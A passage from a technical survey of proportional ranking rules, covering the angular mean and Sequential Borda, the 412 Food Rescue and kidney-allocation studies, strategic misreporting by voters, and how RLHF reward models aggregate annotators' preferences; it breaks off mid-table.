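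Sequential Borda can favour different directions in different batches, and its worst-off voter in the kidney data agrees with 19% of the pairs. A fixed rule therefore leaves these voters much worse off. The gap is smaller in the food data, where the worst-off voter gets 15% under the fixed rule and 30% under Sequential Borda. It almost disappears in two smaller kidney studies, with 17 and 43 people. When the data are reduced to two features, the worst-off person in the first study gets 22% under both rules, and the worst-off person in the second gets 9% under the angular mean and 10% under Sequential Borda. People in these studies were less spread out, with average angles of about 50°.

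The per-batch results are worse. In the two-feature kidney data, the angular mean's per-batch level is 2.1, about twice what per-batch proportionality requires. Yet the worst-off person in a batch agreed with the ranking on an average of only 0.23 of the 45 pairs. Since nobody can agree on a fraction of a pair, at least three quarters of the batches must have had someone who agreed on none. Under Sequential Borda, the worst-off person in a batch agreed on about seven pairs on average.

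The two-feature versions probably exaggerate how much people disagree. Someone who cares mainly about life years gained may have weights close to zero on drinking and crime, so small errors can change which way those weights point. With the other six features removed, these two weights are all that remain of the person's views. Given how changeable Keswani and colleagues found people's answers to be, some of the apparent opposites may be noise.

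Baharav and colleagues also repeated the tests with random voting weights. The angular mean still gave every voter their share in the long run, but its per-batch level on the two-feature kidney data fell to 0.8. They report that the order of the rules did not change, but in their figures for the two-feature Moral Machine data, the ordinary average moved ahead of the angular mean, with a level of 2.4 against 1.5.

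### Samples with opposing camps

The hardest test used polarised groups of voters. Baharav and colleagues drew random samples from the two-feature data and kept only those in which the angles between voters had a standard deviation of at least 65°. That figure would be about 52° for random directions and about 90° for two equal, exactly opposite camps. They kept 100 samples of each size.

As the samples grew, the levels of the angular mean and Sequential Borda rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters. The agreement rate is the level divided by the number of voters, so the worst-off voter's agreement stayed about the same with these two rules. The levels of the average, the median and ordinary Borda stayed near 1 and often fell below it, so the worst-off voter's agreement shrank towards zero with these three.

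With two opposite camps, for instance, the angular mean gives each member of a 30% camp about 30% agreement, whether the camp has three members or 300. Borda's failure shows that making a new ranking for each batch does not protect a minority if the majority keeps its full weight at every place in the ranking.

No sample from the original data, with all its features, was polarised enough to pass the filter. In a separate test with just two types, all five rules gave both types at least their share when their vectors were up to 90° apart. As the angle approached 180°, only the angular mean and Sequential Borda still did.

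### What if items are not evenly spread?

Baharav and colleagues also tested items that weren't spherically symmetric by concentrating them around an axis. They tried five axes for the two types and four for the two-feature data, and gradually increased the concentration. They conclude that the angular mean remained proportional throughout.

These tests were milder than they may seem, because even the most extreme batches contained many comparisons both along and across the axis. Every item stayed on the unit circle, so strongly concentrated items gathered at the two ends of the axis. About half of all pairs then consisted of two items at the same end, which differ mostly across the axis.

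Ordinary correlated features can break the guarantee. Suppose the two opposed types make up 70% and 30% of the population, and the items follow a normal distribution shaped like an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Two equally variable features with a correlation of 0.6 have this shape. There are two angular means, 54° on either side of the majority's vector. If the ellipse's long axis lies midway between the majority's vector and one of these means, the minority agrees with that mean's ranking on only 16% of pairs, about half its share. The other mean gives the minority 32%. Rescaling the features first, so that the ellipse becomes a circle, avoids this problem.

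## How much protection is a proportional share of agreement?

A rule can meet long-run proportionality and still do little for a minority. It might agree with them no more often than a coin toss would. It might also agree for reasons unrelated to their views, or only about items at the bottom of the list. A large group whose members differ slightly may have no claim to a large share of agreement. The literature on proportional rankings discusses the last two problems. The objections about chance and unrelated reasons, and the replies to them, are inferences from published theorems.

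### Is it better than drawing lots?

Suppose 412 Food Rescue drew lots to rank the recipients of every donation. In the long run, everyone would agree with the order of half the pairs of recipients. The lottery would therefore meet long-run proportionality for every type that makes up at most half the population, even though it ignores what people think about distance and need.

A fixed scoring vector can do the same. By the angle formula, a vector at right angles to a type's vector agrees with that type on half of the pairs (1 − 90/180). If nobody cares about a recipient's street number, a rule that ranks by street number alone is at right angles to everyone's vector.

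Baharav and colleagues compare rules by how much agreement the worst-off voter gets. In their two-feature tests, a lottery would have given that voter 50% agreement in every dataset, while Sequential Borda, the best of the five rules, gave 19% to 30%.

However, a lottery wastes agreement that people already have. If everyone holds the same vector, the angular mean gives them all 100%. In the full kidney data, the worst-off participant agrees with the angular mean on only 33% of pairs, but the average participant must agree on at least 66%. This bound follows from the angles between participants' vectors, which average 57° with a standard deviation of about 21°. If the community adopted a random participant's vector, the root mean square of everyone's angles to it would typically be about 61°. The angular mean minimizes the root mean square, which is never less than the average, so the average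 angle to the angular mean is at most about 61°. Long-run proportionality therefore works only as a minimum, alongside some requirement to use the agreement that exists.

The minimum could start from chance instead of from zero. Statisticians often rescale the agreement rate to twice the rate minus one, which is Kendall's tau. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A 30% minority that gets exactly its share of agreement has a tau of −0.4, which meets the proportional standard but is worse than chance.

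Two opposed types cannot both do better than chance, since their agreement rates add up to 100% under any rule. If the minority gets 50%, so does the majority, whether the split is 70 to 30 or 99 to 1. More generally, some fixed vector gives every type more than half of the pairs unless positive multiples of some or all of the types' vectors add up to zero. For example, positive multiples of three vectors spaced 120° apart in a plane can add up to zero, so no fixed rule can give all three types more than half. A vector less than 90° from every type's vector has a positive dot product with each of them, and therefore with any sum of their positive multiples, so that sum cannot be zero. The converse, that such a vector exists whenever no such sum is zero, is a standard result in linear algebra.

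The angular mean may not choose a vector that beats chance for everyone, even when one exists. If two types make up 70% and 30% of a community and their vectors are 150° apart, the angular mean gives them 75% and 42% agreement. The vector halfway between them would give both 58%, but it would ignore the difference in their numbers. A community has to decide whether beating chance for everyone matters more than reflecting the size of each group. A proportional share protects an opposed minority from being shut out completely, which is worth having when the alternative is the majority's own vector, but it doesn't guarantee them more agreement than a coin toss would.

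### Agreement from a feature that nobody cares about

Suppose 70% of people want to favour newer organisations, 30% want to favour older ones, and nobody cares about anything else. If the two features are newness and street number, the majority's vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (−1, 0). Baharav and colleagues also put zero weight on every feature but one in their example of opposed types.

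The angular mean is 54° from the majority's vector, so its weights are about 0.59 on newness and 0.81 on street number (or −0.81, since there are two solutions). It gives the minority 30% of the pairs by putting most of the weight on street number, which neither side cares about. The minority wins a pair when the difference in street numbers happens to override the majority's preference.

This tends to happen when the two organisations are of similar age, which is when the dispute matters least. If we weight each pair by the difference in age, the minority's share falls from 30% to (1 − cos 54°)/2, or about 21%. If the two types took turns, the minority would get 30% by either measure, because it would also win some of the pairs with large differences.

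With three types, the angular mean can ignore everyone's views. Suppose three equally large types hold vectors 120° apart in two features, and nobody cares about a third feature. The angular mean ranks items by the third feature alone. Its vector is 90° from every type's vector, so the average squared angle is 8,100, compared with 9,600 for any type's own vector. Each type agrees with the ranking on 50% of pairs, which is more than its one-third share. But if the types took turns using their own vectors, each would agree on 100% of pairs in its own turn and 33% in the others, an average of 56%.

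Such cases arise only when the types' vectors cancel out. The angular mean θ* is a minimum, so the types' pulls on it must balance. For vectors of length one, this condition is

Σ αⱼ × (lⱼ / sin lⱼ) × θⱼ = S × θ*, where S = Σ αⱼ × lⱼ × cot lⱼ.

Here αⱼ is the share of type j, θⱼ is its vector and lⱼ is its angle from θ*. If every type gives a feature zero weight, the left side does too, so θ* must also ignore the feature unless S is zero. S can be zero only if the positive multiples on the left add up to zero, which can't happen when some vector would let every type beat chance. So when such a vector exists, the angular mean never uses a feature that everyone ignores.

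The angular mean can still give great weight to a feature that people barely care about. If the minority's vector is 179° from the majority's instead of 180°, the minority puts a weight of about 0.02 on street number and the majority puts none, yet the angular mean gives that feature a weight of 0.81.

The street number is only a partial substitute for a lottery, which many people accept as a fair way to settle a dispute. A lottery gives every recipient a new chance each time, while a fixed weight on street number favours the same recipients for as long as the rule lasts. That weight would also be hard to defend to a pantry that asks why it came last, and much harder to a patient. Removing the irrelevant feature does not help the minority, because a linear rule with only one feature must side entirely with one type or the other. For a dispute like this, taking turns is probably better than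 any fixed vector.

### Who comes first?

412 Food Rescue gives each donation to one organisation, so first place matters far more than the order further down. Suppose it ranks ten recipients at a time for the same opposed types of 70% and 30%, and the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. By the minority's scores, the top recipient under the angular mean is on average 0.90 standard deviations worse than a typical recipient, compared with 1.54 under the majority's vector and 0.62 if the types took turns in proportion to their size. The minority agrees with the ranking on 30% of the pairs, but these include too few of the pairs that decide who gets the food.

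Aziz, Lederer and Sharara (2026) study this problem for single rankings in *Proportional Rank Aggregation with Generalized Kemeny Utilities*. In their main example, 60% of people rank six items from A to F and 40% want the reverse. Six items form 15 pairs, so the majority's proportional share is nine pairs and the minority's is six. The ranking A, B, F, E, D, C gives each group exactly its share, but the six pairs ordered as the minority wants are all among the ranking's bottom four items.

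They propose a *weighted agreement* that gives each place in the final ranking its own weight. A type's score for a place is that weight times the number of lower-placed items that the type also wants below the item in that place. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0, the highest possible total is 16 × 5 + 8 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 129. The types can claim 77 and 51 of this total, which are their shares rounded down.

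They also consider a measure that gives a type a point whenever the next place goes to its favourite among the items not yet ranked. There are five points, so the majority can claim three and the minority two. Each cell in the table gives the majority's figure, then the minority's.

| Ranking | Pairs | Weighted agreement | Favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claims* | 9, 6 | 77, 51 | 3, 2 |
| A, B, F, E, D, C | 9, 6 | 112, 17 | 2, 3 |
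| C, D, B, A, E, F | 10, 5 | 77, 52 | 2, 0 |
| A, F, B, E, C, D | 9, 6 | 93, 36 | 3, 2 |
| C, D, A, F, B, E | 9, 6 | 77, 52 | 2, 1 |

The first three rankings are theirs, and each meets the claims under a different measure. The fourth satisfies the claims for both pairs and weighted agreement by putting C and D, which both types consider middling, at the top.

No ranking can satisfy both the claims for weighted agreement and the claims for favourites. To satisfy the claims for favourites, every place must go to one type's favourite, so either A or F comes first. The type whose favourite comes first then has at least 80 of the 129 points, which leaves the other type too few to meet its claim for weighted agreement. A community must therefore decide which kind of agreement to share out. Aziz and colleagues leave open which measure to use in practice.

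### How much can the top count?

A ranking that satisfies every type's claim to weighted agreement always exists if the weights are *tail-bounded*, and some populations have no such ranking if they aren't. With m items and a weight λᵢ for place i, tail-boundedness requires that

λᵢ ≤ 1 + λᵢ₊₁ × (m − i − 1) + λᵢ₊₂ × (m − i − 2) + … + λₘ₋₁ × 1

for every place except the last. In words, a single comparison at one place may count for at most one point more than all later places together.

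An example with three items shows why the weights need a limit. Suppose the weights are 4, 1 and 0, which breaks the condition because the first weight can be at most 2. A third of the population wants the order A, B, C, and the rest want C, B, A. The highest possible total is 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, so the smaller type can claim three points and the larger type six. Because the two types want opposite orders, their points always add up to nine, and both claims can be met only if the smaller type gets exactly three. But it gets at least eight points if A is first, four or five if B is first, and at most one if C is first, so every ranking leaves one type with less than its claim.

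For six items, the limit allows weights as steep as 120, 24, 6, 2, 1 and 0, so a comparison involving first place can count 120 times as much as one between the last two items.

To find a suitable ranking, Aziz and colleagues introduce the *Proportional Sequential Eating rule*. Each type starts with a budget equal to its share of the highest possible total. The rule then fills the ranking from the top, repeating these steps:

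1. Treat each remaining item as one unit of food. Every type eats its least favourite remaining item, at a speed equal to its budget, and moves on to its next least favourite when that item is gone.
2. The last item to disappear takes the next place.
3. Each type pays for what it ate of the other items. The price per unit is the weight of the place or, if this is lower, the total budget divided by the number of remaining items.

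In the worked example, 50% of people rank the items A, B, C, D, E, 25% rank them E, A, B, C, D, and 25% rank them E, D, C, B, A. The weights are 5, 5, 2, 1 and 0. The highest possible total is 40, so the budgets are 20, 10 and 10. The largest type eats all of E and then shares D and C with the second type, while the third type eats A. Only B is left, so it is ranked first. The three types have eaten two, one and one units of the other items at a price of five each, so they have 10, 5 and 5 left.

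A and C then tie for second place, and A wins the tie-break. After that, only the third type has money left, so it decides the remaining order. The final ranking is B, A, E, D, C. The three types get 30, 24 and 10 points, against claims of 20, 10 and 10.

The proof resembles the one for Sequential Borda. A type eats an item only if it prefers every other remaining item, including the one that wins the place, so it pays only for pairs it wants. It cannot overspend, because its share of the food equals its share of the money, and the price cap keeps the total cost of the food from exceeding the total money.

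The last step is to show that less than one unit of money remains at the end. Let M be the most points that the unfilled places can still yield. The money left starts equal to M and always stays below M + 1:

- If the types pay the full weight for a place, the money and M fall by the same amount.
- If the price cap applies, the money left afterwards is equal to the capped price. This is less than the weight of the place, which tail-boundedness limits to one more than the new M.

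At the end, M is zero, so less than one unit is left, and every type gets its claim for the same reason as under Sequential Borda. The rule also satisfies the weighted version of sPJR, the axiom for groups of different rankings.

These results concern single rankings. Neither Aziz and colleagues nor Baharav and colleagues prove that a fixed scoring vector can give each type its share of weighted agreement over time.

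### One large type or thirty small ones?

Like uPJR, the axiom for single rankings, long-run proportionality guarantees little to people whose views are similar but not identical. A type that makes up 30% of the population is entitled to agreement on 30% of pairs, but if those people split into thirty slightly different types of 1%, each type is entitled to only 1%. In real data, the vectors that researchers fit to two people's answers are almost never identical, so in practice every person is a separate type.

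As a result, complete majority rule can pass the test. Suppose 70% of people hold a vector at 0°, and the rest are split into thirty types of 1% each, evenly spread between 165° and 175°. If the community adopts the majority's vector, each small type agrees with between 3% and 8% of pairs, which is more than the 1% it can claim. If all thirty types had the same vector at 170°, majority rule would fail the test, because they would agree with only 5.6% of pairs and could claim 30%.

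With two features, the angular mean is 51° from the majority's vector whether the minority is one type at 170° or thirty types around 170°, because the average angle is the same. The thirty types get between 31% and 37% agreement. The weakness is in the axiom, and a community that adopts the angular mean gets more protection than the axiom requires.

Baharav and colleagues prove their bound only for single types, and there appears to be no published guarantee for groups under a fixed scoring rule. Their argument does extend to groups, however. With two features, it goes as follows:

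1. Measure each type's angle from the angular mean, counting one side as positive and the other as negative. Because the angular mean is a minimum, these angles add up to zero when weighted by population share.
2. Take a group with share α whose members are all on the positive side, at an average angle of L. Move the vector by s = 360° × α in the negative direction.
3. The squared angle to a type at x is now at most (x + s)². For the group's members, measure the other way round the circle, which gives at most (360 − x − s)².
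4. The weighted sum of squared angles changes by at most 720α × ((1 − α) × 180 − L). This is the same expression as in the proof for a single type, except that L is now an average.

If L were greater than (1 − α) × 180°, the move would lower the total, but the total is already at a minimum. So if the items are spherically symmetric, the group's members agree with the rule on at least a fraction α of pairs on average. If a group has members on both sides, the same argument applies to each part separately, so any group's average agreement is at least half its population share. Lederer proves a bound of about a quarter of the share under Sequential Borda, but his bound holds in every batch and for all kinds of items.

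With more than two features, members can lie in different directions from the angular mean, and the argument limits only how far they lie, on average, in any one direction. This changes the guarantee little for near-copies unless they are almost directly opposite the angular mean. If a 30% group lies within 5° of a vector 126° from the angular mean, its guaranteed average falls from 30% to about 29.6%.

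These are averages, so one member can still get much less than another. We can also learn little from them about a loose group whose members agree on only some things. Lederer leaves open how to protect such groups even in a single ranking, partly because there are several ways to define similarity. Two rankings might count as similar because they differ on few pairs, for instance, or because they have the same items at the top.

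Two papers from late 2026 propose different definitions. Halpern and colleagues protect solid coalitions, but if the community chooses only one ranking, their guarantee has no effect unless everyone agrees. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) bases its definition on what groups oppose. The *proportional veto core*, an older idea for elections with one winner, lets a group block candidates in proportion to its size. The paper extends this to every place in a ranking. We can satisfy the basic version by running an eating process like the one above once and ranking the items in reverse order of elimination. A stricter version also covers a group's objections to whole sets of items.

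## Which groups count, and can they gain by misreporting?

Every guarantee for a shared ranking rule takes as given how much each type counts and what its members want. The angular mean gives a type with 30% of the weight at least 30% agreement, whether that weight comes from a census or a guess. A type with no weight is guaranteed none. In practice, someone has to decide who gets a share and find out what those people want.

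### Who had a vote at 412 Food Rescue

Lee and colleagues spent a year working with 23 participants from four groups: the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and the researchers fitted a model (a scoring vector) to the answers. Most participants then wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model. Fifteen participants then compared their two models without knowing which was which, and ten chose the fitted model while five chose the rule they had written. The choice could matter a great deal, since one volunteer's fitted model predicted only 56% of her answers to new questions, while her own rule predicted 80%.

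All but one participant thought a person's voting weight should depend on their role. The researchers averaged the weights participants proposed and split each group's votes evenly among its members.

| Group | Models | Share by headcount | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
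| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

The Borda count of the models' rankings used these weights. For each donation, a dispatcher saw the top twelve organisations and made the final choice. Those twelve often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see the first choices as well.

Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on records of 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers' choices | Combined rule |
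|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The comparison may make the rule look better than it is, because the simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face. It also measures where the food would go, not how often each group agreed with the ranking. Choosing recipients at random had a Gini index of 32, more equal than either method compared, although it represents no one's views.

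### Headcount or stake?

If the three staff members had formed a single type, the angular mean would have guaranteed them 46% agreement under these voting weights but only 13% under equal weights. This gap is far larger than any difference between the Hare and Droop quotas.

Participants gave the groups unequal weights because staff run the whole operation, while donors have little to do with the food once it leaves their doors. Even the donors gave themselves the lowest weight, or tied for it. The people who eat the food had no votes, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know little about how the deliveries work and that the charity had no contact details for them. Seven of the eight recipient organisations in the study together served about 1,170 people a month, so a headcount that included those people would have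 left the charity's staff with almost no weight.

Counting by stake would also favour the clients. Young, who studies participatory methods in technology policy, argues that developers should begin with the people a system affects most. A third basis for shares is contribution. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), which studies AI systems built from parts that different people supply, notes that a community could weight decisions by what each person contributed. At 412 Food Rescue, weighting by contribution would again favour staff, volunteers and donors.

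No theorem about proportionality can determine which of these to use. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) lists the subjectivity of weights among the problems with voting. Letting participants set the weights, as Lee and colleagues did, doesn't remove this subjectivity, since someone must first choose the participants. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a budgeting process in which citizens similarly help set weights for abstract values. Each value then gets a share of the budget to spend, much as a voter does.

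If everyone has equal weight, the angular mean needs no list of groups, because it uses only individual vectors. A list becomes necessary once weights depend on group membership, and people disagree about which groups belong on it. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess the fairness of a credit-rating system. The data had 20 features, and the law protects two of them, age and gender. Participants wanted to check fairness on many of the others too.

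A headcount gives groups an incentive to recruit, since each new member adds weight. Fixed group weights remove that incentive but give people a reason to be counted in the group where they have more influence. At 412 Food Rescue, for example, a donor who also drove deliveries would have had more influence as a volunteer.

### When the learned preferences are wrong

Under the bound that Baharav and colleagues prove, a rule 9° from the angular mean can lower any type's agreement by up to five percentage points. A type with 30% of the population would still agree with the rule on at least 25% of pairs. A type with 5% could lose its whole entitlement, because it may already be 171° from the angular mean, and another 9° would put it directly opposite the rule.

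An error in estimating a type's vector can do the same damage even if the community computes the angular mean perfectly, because the theorem's guarantee then applies to the estimated vector. If the type's true vector is 9° away from the estimate, the type may get up to five points less agreement than promised.

Adding more people reduces the error in the rule, but not the loss a person can suffer from an error in their own vector. With two features and views that are not too spread out, the angular mean is the average of everyone's angles, so independent errors mostly cancel. If 100 people count equally and the errors in their vectors have a standard deviation of 20°, the rule's error has a standard deviation of only 2°. But a person whose own vector is off by 20° can still lose 11 percentage points of agreement, which is far more than the one point they are entitled to.

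Errors with a common cause don't cancel out. When one staff member in the food study compared pairs of organisations, she cared most about travel time because the questions reminded her of daily operations. When she wrote an explicit rule, she favoured income and poverty. She ultimately kept the model fitted to her comparisons. If many people respond as she did, the researchers' choice of method will shift the shared rule.

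### Answers that change from day to day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session. The results cover 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

When one patient had a clear advantage, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the four repeated comparisons that divided the participants, 10% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice (the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%). Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer to a repeated comparison.

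Haste does not seem to cause the inconsistency, since people in the larger study took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their minds most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This makes a scoring vector harder to learn. Almost any reasonable vector gives the same answer to an easy question, so close calls provide the most information about it.

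Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two linear models of the same person agreed on 85% of all possible comparisons in the first study and 83% in the second. Models of two different people agreed on 80% and 78%, but these models used data from all of each person's sessions, which makes them less noisy, so the small gap understates how consistent people are. A simulated participant who followed one fixed policy throughout is a better benchmark. Its session models agreed on only 90% and 89% of comparisons, which suggests that more than half of the disagreement between a real person's session models comes from having too little data per session.

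The later study by Keswani and colleagues, with 404 people, found a similar rate of changed answers. It also found that models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers compared 147 people who were relatively stable in both their answers and their models with 153 who were unstable in both. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. In three of four tests, its errors for that group also increased with time since training.

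Equal weights therefore don't protect everyone equally. A person with changeable views has the same share as everyone else, but the rule protects a less accurate version of those views.

It is also unclear whether the rule should use a person's early or later answers. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers better evidence, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. Their sessions covered at most two weeks, while a charity might use a ranking rule for years.

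### Why proportional rules reward some lies

Some errors in reported preferences may be deliberate. Proportional approval voting (PAV) is not *strategyproof*, meaning that a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. Suppose six voters fill three seats. One approves p and q, three approve p, q and b, and two approve p, q and a. PAV elects p, q and b, with a score of 10 against 9.67 for p, q and a. If one of a's supporters instead votes for a alone, p, q and a win by 8.83 to 8.5, and that voter gets three approved winners instead of two. Hiding support for p and q, who win anyway, makes the voter look poorly represented, so their vote for a counts for more under PAV.

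In *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, Peters (2021) proves that the conflict goes well beyond PAV. No approval-based committee rule is strategyproof, proportional and weakly efficient when there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of seats. The theorem uses a weak form of proportionality that applies only when the ballots divide voters into separate parties. When the number of voters is not a multiple of the number of seats, a computer search found some rules that meet all three conditions, but nobody has a short description of them. With stronger proportionality axioms, the conflict returns for every large enough electorate.

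Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, prove a similar result for voters who approve whole parties. They then consider a weaker condition, under which only voters who approve none of the elected parties must be unable to gain by lying. Most common rules fail even that. Only one of the rules that score committees as PAV does, but with different weights, passes. It counts only a voter's first approved winner, so it ignores a large group's claim to a second seat.

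### Pretending to be further away

These theorems are about committees, but the angular mean has the same weakness. Suppose 70% of people hold a vector at 0° and 30% hold one at 60°, and the items are spread evenly in all directions. The angular mean is at 18°. The table shows how each group's agreement changes if the minority reports a different vector while the majority tells the truth. Agreement is measured against each group's true vector.

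| Minority's report | Angular mean | Minority's agreement | Majority's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° (the truth) | 18° | 77% | 90% |
| 150° | 45° | 92% | 75% |
| 170° | 51° | 95% | 72% |
| 190° | −51° | 38% | 72% |

Under the angular mean, a group's pull grows with its distance, which protects a distant minority but also rewards a group for pretending to be distant. Averaging the vectors protects the minority less and rewards lying less. If all vectors have the same length, the average is at 17° when the minority is honest, and no lie can move it beyond about 25°, which raises the minority's agreement only from 76% to 81%.

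Under the angular mean, a type that reports truthfully gets at least its share whatever the others report, because Baharav and colleagues' theorem holds for any set of reports. In this example, the minority cannot push a truthful majority below 70% by lying. The majority can lose only the agreement it had above that level, which exists because the two types' views are fairly similar.

A group that misreports loses this protection, because the theorem covers only the vector the group reports. The last row of the table shows that once the minority's report passes the point opposite the majority's vector, the angular mean jumps to the other side, leaving the minority far worse off than if it had reported honestly.

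The majority can also exaggerate. If the minority reports 150° and the majority responds by reporting −29°, the rule moves back from 45° to about 25°. The two reports are now 179° apart, although the real views differ by only 60°. If the majority goes two degrees further, to −31°, the rule jumps to about −85°. The majority then agrees with the rule on 53% of pairs and the minority on 20%, so both groups lose heavily even though each had a reason to exaggerate.

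A median would remove the incentive to misreport in this example. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) notes that a median rule is strategyproof when people report a range of acceptable actions. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, within a broad class of rules, a rule can prevent manipulation only if it decides each issue using only people's views on that issue. Taking the median weight for each feature meets this condition, but with two types it follows the majority, as does the geometric median here. The minority then agrees with the ranking on 67% of pairs whether or not it misreports, which is less than it gets by reporting honestly under the angular mean.

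Strategyproofness can be a matter of degree. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) defines a voter's *strategic gain* as the largest factor by which misreporting can improve the result for them. If we measure results by angle, the minority's best misreports reduce the angle between the rule and the minority's true preferences from 42° to just over 6°, a gain of almost seven.

### How easy would it be to cheat?

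Lee and colleagues did not expect much manipulation. They argue that a participant's model takes part in many unpredictable decisions, so its effect on future outcomes is too indirect to exploit, though they call for tests in real use. This argument is weaker for a fixed scoring vector than for a system that holds a new vote for every donation, because participants can gain by misreporting without predicting any particular donation. A large pantry that wants more food only has to push up the weight on organisation size, which then helps it in every batch.

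One person's influence is usually small. With two features and 23 people who count equally, someone who exaggerates by 90° typically moves the angular mean by about 4°, which changes any agreement rate by about two percentage points at most. But a staff member with 15.3% of the votes could move the mean by about 14°, which could change an agreement rate by up to nearly eight points. Unequal weights therefore give the people with the most influence the most opportunity to cheat. A group that coordinates its answers can have as much influence as one person with the group's combined weight.

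A liar also needs to know roughly where everyone else stands, both to choose a direction and to avoid going too far. Lee and colleagues showed participants the average model of each stakeholder group, which reassured many of them that they shared the same principles. A strategic participant could use the same charts to decide which way to exaggerate. A community could collect everyone's final answers before it publishes any models, but then people couldn't reconsider their views after seeing what others think.

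Checking for consistent answers would not catch a careful liar. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's accuracy might measure the quality of participation, because accuracy was low for people who said they had applied their rules inconsistently. Yet in Boerstler and colleagues' data, the simulated participant with a fixed policy was more consistent than the average real participant. Someone who invents a simple rule and follows it in every answer would probably look more reliable than an honest person who finds the choices hard.

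## Can language models be trained to give groups proportional influence?

Developers commonly shape a language model's answers with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer pools these choices and fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the reward of x minus the reward of y.
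3. The developer tunes the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

A reward model is a shared ranking rule because it scores every answer the same way, no matter who asked. Peters's emoji example shows where a minority can lose its influence. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers that are identical except that one has emojis, and 60% of annotators prefer the one without. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model still reflects the 60–40 split.

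The minority loses influence in the third step. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard formula in which the tuned model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the answer's original probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The plain answer appears 60% of the time if β is 1, 98% of the time if β is 0.1, and always if there is no penalty. The result is proportional at one setting, but only by coincidence.

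### What pooled comparisons leave out

Pooling also discards information that a proportional rule needs. Here are three possible populations of annotators, each split evenly between one ranking of three answers and its reverse.

| Population | Half want | Half want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B |
| 3 | A, C, B | B, C, A |

In all three populations, annotators split 50–50 on every pair, so the pooled comparisons are identical. Each type is entitled to agreement on one of the three pairs (half of three, rounded down). The table contains all six possible rankings, so whichever one the developer picks is the exact reverse of what half the people want in one of these populations. Therefore, no method that picks a ranking from pooled comparisons alone can guarantee every type its entitlement.

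Fixed scoring vectors have the same problem. If half of all people hold θ and half hold −θ, people split 50–50 on every pair, whatever θ is. The angular mean is at right angles to both vectors, but a developer can't compute it without knowing θ.

Linking each annotator's answers solves this problem. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the other two populations they prefer C to B. Peters therefore calls for datasets that identify who made each judgement. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one way to use such data. The method learns a shared set of basic reward functions, then fits a short list of weights for each annotator from very few comparisons. Each annotator's weights are a scoring vector, so the angular mean could combine them across annotators.

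### Reward models as linear ranking rules

A reward model typically turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and computes a weighted sum. If the embedding stays fixed during training, the reward model is a linear ranking rule. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call the study of such rules *linear social choice*. They focus on two axioms:

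- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some scoring vector orders every pair as the majority wants, the rule produces that ranking.

They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model and a broad class of similar methods can violate both. The first failure is surprising because an answer can get a lower reward than one that everyone likes less.

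*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens. It treats written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. In the example below, which follows the paper's construction, two thirds of the votes on each pair go to the more helpful answer and one third to the more harmless one.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
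|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| R | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.5 |
| S | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.9 |

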